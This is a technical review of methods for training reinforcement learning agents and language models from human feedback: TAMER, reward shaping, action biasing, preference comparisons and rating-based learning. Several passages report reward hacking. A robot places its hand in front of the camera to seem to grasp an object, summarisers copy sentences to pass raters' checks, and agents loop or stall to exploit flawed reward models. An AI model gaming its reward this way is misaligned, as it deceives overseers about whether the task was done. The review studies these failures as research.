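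Either signal alone leads the agent to finish. Finishing is worth 1 under the task reward, while stepping back first and finishing later is worth 0.81. A TAMER agent would also finish, because Ĥ is 1 for finishing and 0 for stepping back. But if the agent adds Ĥ to the reward, finishing is worth 2, while going back and forth forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, so the agent never finishes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a similar example of a soccer player that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

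Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let Φ be 0 in A, 1 in B and 0 once the episode is over. Stepping forward then earns a bonus of 0.9, but stepping back costs 1. The totals from B are:

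| Behaviour from B | Task reward alone | With Ĥ added | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Step back, step forward, finish | 0.81 | 2.52 | −0.19 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 4.74 | −1 |

The potential-based bonus lowers every total by exactly 1, which is Φ(B), so finishing is still best. The same thing happens in any task. From a starting state s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

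[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Whatever the agent does, its total changes by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A potential-based bonus isn't guaranteed to speed up learning, however. In an agent that keeps a separate value for each state, it has the same effect as starting the value function at V(s) = Φ(s), so it helps to the extent that Φ is a good first guess at the values.

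Ĥ doesn't have the required form because it rates an action instead of measuring a change between two states. A designer could try to convert it into a potential. The theorem also covers only bonuses that stay fixed, so another option is to gradually reduce Ĥ's influence to zero, so that the final policy depends only on the task reward.

### Eight techniques on Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tried both options and several others. From the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents for them, they took the best trainer's model and one from a trainer whose agent had scored near the middle. Training had ended, so both models stayed fixed while Sarsa(λ) learned the task from its usual reward, using Ĥ in one of eight ways. They ran each technique at least 30 times for 500 episodes and reported results for the best of the four to six weights they tried.

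| Technique | What it does with Ĥ | Total reward over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the task reward, with β fading | Better than Sarsa(λ) |
| Extra feature | Adds Ĥ to the inputs of the Q model | Worse than Sarsa(λ) |
| Initial values | Trains Q to match a multiple of Ĥ before learning starts | No consistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to Q when choosing actions and when updating Q | Better than Sarsa(λ) |
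| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing actions, with β fading | Best with both models |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's action with a probability that fades from 1 | Second best |
| Potential-based shaping | Adds the change in the state's highest Ĥ to the reward | Little effect |

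With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the whole run than a TAMER agent that followed the model alone. Almost all the techniques that finished ahead of Sarsa(λ) were still ahead when Sarsa(λ) had 1,000 episodes to learn instead of 500.

These results depend on the initial Q values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when they were all 0, which is optimistic because a good policy takes up to about 120 steps to reach the goal and loses a point for each. With this start, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. If Ĥ steers the agent towards good actions, their values fall first, and the agent then favours the bad ones. Knox and Stone therefore also started the values at about −120, so that the values of good actions would rise when the agent tried them. The table shows results for this pessimistic start. With the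 optimistic start, reward shaping was the only technique that consistently finished above Sarsa(λ), so the case against it is less clear than it appears from the table.

Potential-based shaping did little, even though it was the technique closest to the theorem. Knox and Stone suggest that this is because human signals mainly show which action is better in a given state, which is all TAMER needs, and carry little information about which state is better. If a trainer gives about +1 to the right action everywhere, the highest Ĥ is about 1 in every state, so the difference between any two states is close to 0. But Knox and Stone note that the trainers may have given this kind of feedback because they were training a TAMER agent, in which case another system might get more information about states.

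### Guiding actions or changing the reward

The 2010 experiment can't show by itself that guiding actions is better, because fading may explain the results. Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing all did well, and all three faded Ĥ out by multiplying its weight or probability by 0.98 after each episode. The four worst techniques didn't use fading.

Knox and Stone (2012) ran a better test in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. They retested the four successful techniques on Mountain Car and added Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the Cart Pole model. They again faded Ĥ out in every technique except Q augmentation, so fading can't explain a difference between reward shaping and action biasing.

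A technique succeeded fully if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing did this on both Mountain Car and Cart Pole. Q augmentation succeeded fully on Cart Pole, but did significantly worse there than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping improved on Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car, but on Cart Pole even its best weight made no significant difference.

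Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to the choice of β. This matters because a designer who has to test six values of β on a real robot may use more trials on tuning than the trainer's feedback saves.

The two-state task shows why guiding actions might work better. With action biasing and β = 1, an agent in B that has learned the correct Q values compares 1 + 1 for finishing with 0.81 + 0 for stepping back, so it finishes. Ĥ affects which actions the agent tries but not the rewards it learns from, so the agent's Q values still estimate the real task reward. With reward shaping, Ĥ can influence the agent's choices only by changing those estimates.

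Q augmentation does both. If the agent uses Q + βĤ in place of Q, Sarsa's error becomes

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

which is the same as

r + β[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second term is a potential-based bonus whose potential depends on both the state and the action. Q augmentation is therefore action biasing plus a form of reward shaping, and its results fell between those of the two. Knox and Stone conclude that a technique does better the more directly it affects the choice of actions and the less it interferes with the update to Q.

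This is fairly good evidence, but on Mountain Car, Knox and Stone tuned the settings for Sarsa(λ) alone and then kept them for every technique. A step size that suits a reward of −1 per step may not suit a reward with βĤ added. Action biasing doesn't change the reward or the update, so the original settings probably suit it better. Retuning each technique might have narrowed the gap.

A third task provides some support. Knox and Stone report that Sridharan (2011) found action biasing helpful in keepaway, a simulated soccer exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two others. Sridharan gave Ĥ more weight the more it agreed with the learned Q values on which action to take.

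### Fading out a mistaken trainer

A trainer's mistakes can still do harm when feedback is used to guide actions. Suppose accelerating left is worth −100 in some state and accelerating right is worth −95, but Ĥ is +1 for left and −1 for right. With β = 10, action biasing gives left a score of −90 and right a score of −105, so the agent goes left. It switches to right only when β falls below 2.5, which takes 69 episodes if β shrinks by 2% per episode. The agent also needs to try going right occasionally in the meantime, or it won't learn that the action is worth −95.

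Faster fading would correct the mistake sooner, but it would also discard good advice sooner. A fixed schedule also doesn't work for a trainer who wants to step in halfway through. Knox and Stone therefore developed a version in which the agent learns from human feedback and the task's reward at the same time, and Ĥ has more weight in situations where the trainer has recently given feedback.

The program describes each situation with features between 0 and 1 and keeps a *trace* for each feature. During training, the trace rises whenever its feature is active, up to a maximum of 1, and at other times it decays. The weight on Ĥ is

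β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the f's are the current features, the e's are their traces, and c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose there are three features with traces of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and c is 100. In a situation with features 1, 0.5 and 0, the weight is 100 × (0.9 + 0.25)/1.5, or about 77. In one where only the third feature is active, the weight is 0 and the agent relies entirely on what it has learned from the task reward.

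One of the researchers trained this version on Mountain Car and Cart Pole, starting either from the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes. Action biasing and control sharing both beat Sarsa(λ) in every condition. The smallest gain came from control sharing with late training on Cart Pole, which still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer knew the algorithm well.

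Training from the start gave the most reward over a whole run. Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should discard what the agent has already learned. They compared equal stretches of learning after training began. Agents that had first learned alone did better than agents trained from the start in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they got fewer episodes of training. So a late trainer can build on what the agent already knows.

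With control sharing, the agent keeps switching between TAMER's policy and its own, which can make its behaviour erratic and hard to rate during live training. Action biasing can guide the agent more gently, but some tasks need stronger control. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a 2018 method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions during training and a classifier learns to block them too. They compare it to TAMER combined with reinforcement learning, but without positive feedback.

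### DQN-TAMER and feedback that stops

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, carried action biasing over to neural networks. One network learns Q from the task reward, using a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network version of Q-learning. A second learns Ĥ as in Deep TAMER. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

and sometimes a random one. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% per time step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

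The experiments used simulated trainers, programs that gave only +1 or −1, sometimes responded one or two steps late, and often didn't respond at all. In some tests, the feedback stopped permanently after 30 episodes. The tasks were an 8-by-8 maze and Taxi, in which the agent picks up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and takes them to their destination. The programs gave +1 for any move that reduced the distance to the current target, measured as if there were no walls, so they gave −1 for necessary detours. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for a trainer who is helpful but sometimes wrong.

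Adding human feedback to DQN's reward improved learning in the maze when the feedback came without delay, but not when it came late. Deep TAMER performed particularly badly with infrequent feedback, and it stopped improving once the feedback ended because it had nothing else to learn from. DQN-TAMER performed best both with infrequent feedback and in the tests where feedback stopped, where it could keep using the task reward.

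This comparison adds only limited evidence for guiding actions, because the two agents handled delayed feedback differently. The reward-shaping agent added each signal to the reward when it arrived, while DQN-TAMER spread it over recent steps to allow for delay. A shaping agent that first learned Ĥ in the same way might have kept its advantage. The experiment is better evidence that an agent needs to allow for delay and needs a second source of information when the trainer leaves.

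Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to navigate a real maze using a person's facial expressions. A camera program counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The car learned to navigate the maze even though the program got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. This was a demonstration, and they don't report how the other methods would have performed with the same facial feedback.

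### Recent methods: permanent bonuses and abrupt exits

GUIDE instead adds trainers' continuous ratings directly to the task reward. Its success in the mazes is the best counterexample to the advice to leave the reward alone. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach because it works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and because they found it difficult to combine a task reward with feedback that the agent treats as a value. Action biasing is also harder with continuous actions, since the agent can't check every action to find the one with the highest Q + βĤ.

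The reward values in GUIDE's mazes may have helped discourage endless wandering. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the target, while ratings run from −1 to +1. Even constant top ratings would only cancel the step penalty, so the agent couldn't build up a positive total by wandering forever. The two-state task has no step penalty, so the same praise made endless wandering worthwhile.

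GUIDE doesn't fade out the trainer's influence either, so any error in the network that replaces the trainer remains part of the agent's goal. Ji and Chen suspected that trainers' standards shift. To check, they plotted short stretches of behaviour from GUIDE's recordings, with similar stretches close together. Neighbouring stretches often had very different ratings, especially in the mazes. That fits their suspicion, but random mistakes in the ratings would produce much the same plot.

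Some other recent methods limit the advice instead. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds human feedback to the task reward but collects it selectively, based on uncertainty in the agent's value estimates, and gives more weight to trainers who seem reliable. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), the advice comes from a model that processes images and text rather than from a person. The agent learns to imitate the model's suggested actions early in training, except where its own value estimates already favour them, and stops imitating the model at a fixed step. This guarantees that any bad advice ends, but someone has to guess in advance when the agent will no longer need advice.

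## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A trainer who rates an agent live can rate only what it does while they are watching. Deep reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent then trained on the model's predicted rewards, mostly without anyone watching.

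In 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues had already applied learning from comparisons to small tasks with hand-made features, asking people to compare whole runs of an agent. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, mainly because they asked people to compare clips, which are quicker to judge than whole runs.

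### From pairs of clips to a reward model

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the rewards that the reward model r̂ predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The person picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
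3. Supervised learning refits r̂ to the comparisons collected so far.

The person judges whole clips, but r̂ has to give a reward to every single step. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

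If the predicted returns are 2 and 1, the probability is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the returns matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same result. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the comparisons:

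loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person picked clip 1, and the other way round if they picked clip 2. For a tie, both are 0.5. The loss leaves out pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Gradient descent increases R₁ − R₂ if they pick clip 1 and decreases it if they pick clip 2. The gradient with respect to R₁ − R₂ has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

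Choosing a clip therefore always raises its predicted return relative to the other clip's. This avoids the problem TAMER had on the TurtleBot, where a single press of the reward button lowered the estimate for an action the trainer approved of.

The model can't learn from one comparison which steps in the better clip were good. If the robot in that clip hops well but wobbles halfway through, the model assigns some of the credit to the wobble. It can correct this later, when wobbling appears in clips that people reject.

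People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. If the predicted returns of two clips differ by 10 and the rater picks the worse clip, the loss is about 10, and training may distort the model to fit that one mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability of picking the worse clip then never falls below 5%, so the same mistake has a loss of only about 3.

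Comparisons can't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. Adding 5 per step, for example, raises the returns of two clips equally if they have the same number of steps. Knox and Stone's maze experiments showed that such a constant can matter a lot when reaching the goal ends the episode. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, because those endings could reveal information about the task. For example, when a robot fell, the episode continued and the agent received a penalty that it had to learn about. This change also makes the unknown constant harmless, since the agent can't gain or lose reward by changing how long an episode lasts.

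The formula assumes that a single number can describe how good each clip is. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can reproduce.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Most pairs of clips add little information, because the reward model can already predict which clip a person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions to get r̂. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs for which the three models' predictions varied most. This variation is a crude measure of how useful an answer would be, and on some tasks selecting pairs this way worked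 worse than choosing them at random.

The timing of the questions mattered more. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, using an untrained agent's behavior, and the rest at a gradually falling rate as the agent improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

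### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

For the main experiments, contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with the person replaced by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. This separates the limits of the method from the raters' mistakes.

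On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward is also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they worked clearly better. People were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

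Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed:

- **BeamRider and Pong:** the program's answers matched or came close to training on the true score, even with only 3,300 comparisons.
- **Seaquest and Q\*bert:** the program's answers eventually led to nearly the same level, but more slowly. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
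- **Space Invaders and Breakout:** the agents improved a lot but never matched training on the true score.
- **Enduro:** people beat the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car in this racing game, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

On most of the games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

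The researchers also taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, adds that the backflip agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

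These agents learn to do whatever looks good to the rater, which isn't always what the rater wants. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth fixed this case.

### Replacing comparisons with exact scores

Christiano and colleagues tested training the reward model r̂ on numbers instead of comparisons. A program labeled each clip with its true total reward, and they trained r̂ to predict that total, using squared error as the loss. All the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, came from the program rather than from people.

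On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scale of the rewards was the problem. Suppose three clips have true total rewards of 1, 2 and 100, and the model predicts 1.5, 1.5 and 90. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 100, so training concentrates almost entirely on the third clip, although the model already ranks it correctly. With comparisons, the third clip contributes almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on telling the first two apart.

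On the Atari games, neither kind of label consistently did better, though they often gave quite different results on the same game. The researchers had clipped each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, which removed the problem of scale because the model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. They couldn't do the same for the robots because the relative size of the rewards matters there.

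The experiment is therefore good evidence against fitting raw scores with squared error when the scores vary widely, but much weaker evidence against human ratings. A person choosing among "bad", "fair" and "good" would never give scores as far apart as 1 and 100, so the scale problem would be smaller. A person would also be less consistent than the program, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of that inconsistency.

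Christiano and colleagues gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons. They say they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on behaviours like the backflip, but they report no measurements of this. Some of the same researchers write in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) that people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. They add that comparisons were "almost as useful" on synthetic tasks, which suggests that exact numbers had a slight edge there.

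Another test in the 2017 paper is relevant to TAMER because it varied how much behaviour each label covered. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range.

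### How the method differs from TAMER

The two methods differ in much more than the form of feedback:

| | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | The agent's last action or last few actions | Which of two clips is better |
| Viewing | Live | Recorded |
| Who chooses what to judge | The trainer, by deciding when to press a key | A program |
| What the model predicts | The trainer's rating of an action | A reward for each step |
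| Discount factor γ | 0 | 0.995 for robots, 0.99 for Atari |
| Human time | 15 minutes for Deep TAMER's Bowling agents, after practice | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| Steps of experience with the trainer or during training | About 18,000 in those 15 minutes | 50 million for each Atari game |

The two methods differ in what people judge as well as in their discount factors. TAMER needs trainers who look ahead, because the agent doesn't. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, told their contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. For example, having more lives left at the start of a clip shouldn't count in an agent's favour. The learning algorithm could then work out the long-term consequences. In practice, people sometimes rewarded progress anyway, and in Enduro this helped.

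Comparisons also remove one cause of the loops that far-sighted agents fell into, the trainers' habit of praising nearly everything. A generous rater who compares two clips still has to choose one, so the agent can't collect excess praise by looping. The agent can still find loops that the reward model wrongly scores highly, such as the endless rallies in Pong.

Showing raters recorded clips removes the problem of reaction delay, because each answer clearly refers to the two clips on the screen. It also removes most of the uncertainty about what silence means, because a rater who has no preference can answer "tie".

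A person who compares clips has less control over teaching the agent than a TAMER trainer does. A TAMER trainer can respond to a mistake immediately, or keep punishing an action until the agent tries something else. A rater of clips has to wait until the program happens to show a clip of the mistake, and the rater's answer affects the agent only after the reward model has learned from it and the agent has practised some more.

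The main benefit is that the agent can learn from far more experience than anyone watches. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. Watching the whole run at normal speed would take more than 900 hours.

### Ten million steps against a few thousand

Warnell and colleagues argue that to get this benefit, the comparison method needs on the order of 10 million simulator steps while the person is giving feedback, whereas Deep TAMER learned a good policy in "just a few thousand" steps. Their number for Deep TAMER is a little low. At about 20 steps per second, a 15-minute session has 18,000 steps, and the agents had taken about 8,400 when they overtook their trainers. But the comparison method's Atari runs took five times as many steps as Warnell and colleagues say, so the gap is still very large.

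The two groups never trained agents on the same task, so it doesn't follow that TAMER is a thousand times more efficient. Bowling, which suits Deep TAMER well, wasn't one of the seven Atari games in the comparison experiments. The few thousand steps also don't include the simulated play that Deep TAMER's encoder learned from beforehand.

The backflip agent also had to learn more on its own. A Bowling trainer can see whether the agent is standing in the right place and tell it so, which amounts to telling it what to do. A person comparing two attempts at a backflip can see which is closer, but doesn't know which joints the robot should have moved. The agent has to discover that by trial and error, which takes most of the 70 hours. People gave about the same amount of feedback in both cases, roughly 1,000 signals for Bowling and 900 comparisons for the backflip.

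More fundamentally, the two groups were trying to save different things. Christiano and colleagues wanted to save human time and treated simulation as cheap. They estimated that a day-long Atari run on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25, while 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. These figures make it hard to accept Warnell and colleagues' claim that the method requires "extremely powerful hardware". But their objection holds for a physical robot with no good simulator, where 10 million steps at 20 per second would take nearly six days of continuous running.

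Bowling might also have been a bad game for the comparison method, which relies on the kind of deep reinforcement learner that had played it poorly even after days of training. The method might do better if raters rewarded a well-aimed ball before it reached the pins, as they rewarded progress in Enduro, but neither group tried this.

### From clips to text

A language model can write several answers to the same prompt in seconds, and nobody has a formula for which one is best. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the method to this problem using a version of GPT-2, an early language model. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best one. Reading the prompt takes time, so it makes sense to have people compare four continuations each time instead of two.

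The formula extends easily to a choice among four texts. If the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probability that the person picks the first is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 0.61. The model now scores each text as a whole instead of scoring each step.

Training on the reward model alone could push the language model into writing nonsense that happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

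reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely as it was originally, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score, and keeps the writing coherent when people have judged only its style.

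With 5,000 labels, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 labels made hardly any difference. The models did worse at summarising. After 60,000 labels, they mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and people still preferred the article's first three sentences to the models' summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. If so, the models learned to pass that quick check, much as the robot learned to appear to grasp the object.

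Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected a large set of comparisons between summaries and got much better results. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised learning. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, though, so the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed.

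The next step was to train a model to follow instructions in general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which learned first from answers that people had written and then from people's rankings of the model's own answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

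These results show that human judgements can greatly improve a language model, but not that comparisons worked better than ratings would have, because the baseline models hadn't learned from any human judgements of their output.

### Comparing groups of clips

Judging one pair at a time is slow and dull, and the rater can't choose what to look at. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that addresses both problems. It arranges all the recorded clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the program turns this one answer into eight pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. The interface also suggests groups on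 which the reward models disagree.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used both this interface and the standard one to teach the hopping robot, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7% more labelled pairs with the new interface, though several pairs can come from one decision, so this doesn't mean they made 86.7% more decisions. According to the true reward, 10.8% of the pairs from the new interface were labelled wrongly, compared with 12.8% for the standard one. Robots taught with the new interface scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for the standard one, but with ten people Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that this difference is statistically significant. Participants found the new interface more useful but more mentally demanding.

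Kompatscher and colleagues' main result is a 69% improvement in the agents' final performance, measured with simulated raters on six tasks. These raters chose groups using the true returns, which a person can only estimate by watching the clips. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of pairs, the advantage over standard comparisons shrank and was no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting more pairs out of each decision.

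Another way to get more information from each pair is to ask several questions about it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two videos of a robot and compare them on several criteria, and for open-ended tasks they name the criteria themselves. This takes less time per label than asking for one overall preference. As a robot got better at folding shorts, people paid less attention to the overall quality of the fold and more to wrinkles and final alignment. Knox and Stone had expected TAMER's trainers to raise their standards in the same way, but here the labels record which standard each person was applying.

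## Learning a reward function from graded ratings of segments

Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) borrows from both TAMER and the comparison method. As in TAMER, a person judges one piece of behaviour at a time. RbRL takes its recorded segments, its reward model and a learner that considers future rewards from Christiano and colleagues, so it differs from their method mainly in using ratings instead of comparisons.

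White, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them, Vernon Lawhern and Nicholas Waytowich, had also worked on Deep TAMER. After each clip, a person rates it on a fixed scale, which can have two classes ("bad" and "good") or as many as the designer likes. White and colleagues wanted raters to be able to rate two clips as both bad, which a comparison doesn't allow. They also object that TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which may not give the best policy when a robot's movements are continuous.

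### How RbRL learns from classes

RbRL has to connect words such as "ok" to the returns that the reward model predicts. Nobody can say in advance which returns should count as "ok", and the scale shifts as the model learns. The method deals with this in four steps:

1. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment, discounting later ones, to get its predicted return R̂. Rescale these so that the lowest return in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: R̃ = (R̂ − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
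2. Sort the segments by R̃ and place the class boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the person put in it. If the person rated 30 of 100 segments "bad", the first boundary goes halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest returns.
3. For each segment, work out the probability that the person would choose each class. Class i, with boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, gets a score of exp[−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)], and dividing by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities Q(i).
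4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log Q for the class the person actually chose, added up over all the segments.

In step 3, the product of the two brackets is negative only when R̃ lies between the class's boundaries, so the class that contains R̃ gets the highest score. The constant k sets the assumed reliability of the ratings.

Suppose a person has rated six segments on a three-class scale, and the current reward model predicts these returns:

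| Segment | Predicted return | Normalised return | Person's rating | Model's most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | bad | bad |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | bad | bad |
| C | 5 | 0.3 | ok | bad |
| D | 7 | 0.5 | bad | ok |
| E | 9 | 0.7 | ok | ok |
| F | 12 | 1 | good | good |

The person used "bad" three times, "ok" twice and "good" once. The first boundary therefore goes between the third and fourth segments, at 0.4, and the second between the fifth and sixth, at 0.85. The model now assigns each rating as often as the person did, but it ranks C and D in the wrong order.

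With k = 10, segment D gets scores of exp(−0.5) for "bad", exp(0.35) for "ok" and exp(−1.75) for "good". The probabilities are about 0.28, 0.65 and 0.08. The person rated D "bad", so its loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.29. A rating of "ok" would have given a loss of 0.44. Training lowers D's predicted return and raises C's until C's is higher.

The probability of "ok" for D depends heavily on k. It would be 0.93 with k = 30 but only 0.37 with k = 1, slightly above the one-in-three chance of a random guess.

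White and colleagues matched the proportions because strict and lenient raters may use the classes at very different rates. If a strict rater calls 80% of the clips "bad", the "bad" class covers the lowest 80% of predicted returns.

With only two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. If B is the boundary between them, the probability of "good" is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(R̃ − B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip. Rating a clip "good" has the same effect as preferring it to an imaginary borderline clip. White and colleagues' user study used two classes, so it mainly tested whether people do better when they compare a clip with another one on the screen or with a borderline clip they imagine.

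### A study with 20 people

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who didn't know the tasks. Seven taught Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move right as fast as possible. Another seven taught a simulated swimmer, and six taught the one-legged hopping robot to do a backflip. Participants first watched examples of good and bad behaviour. Each then used both RbRL and the comparison method for 30 minutes apiece, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. They rated single clips in RbRL and judged pairs in the comparison method, and every clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. The agents learned during the session and then continued without the participant until they had taken 4 million steps.

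People gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. The gap was largest on Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this to pairs of clips that looked very similar. But each comparison involves two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.03).

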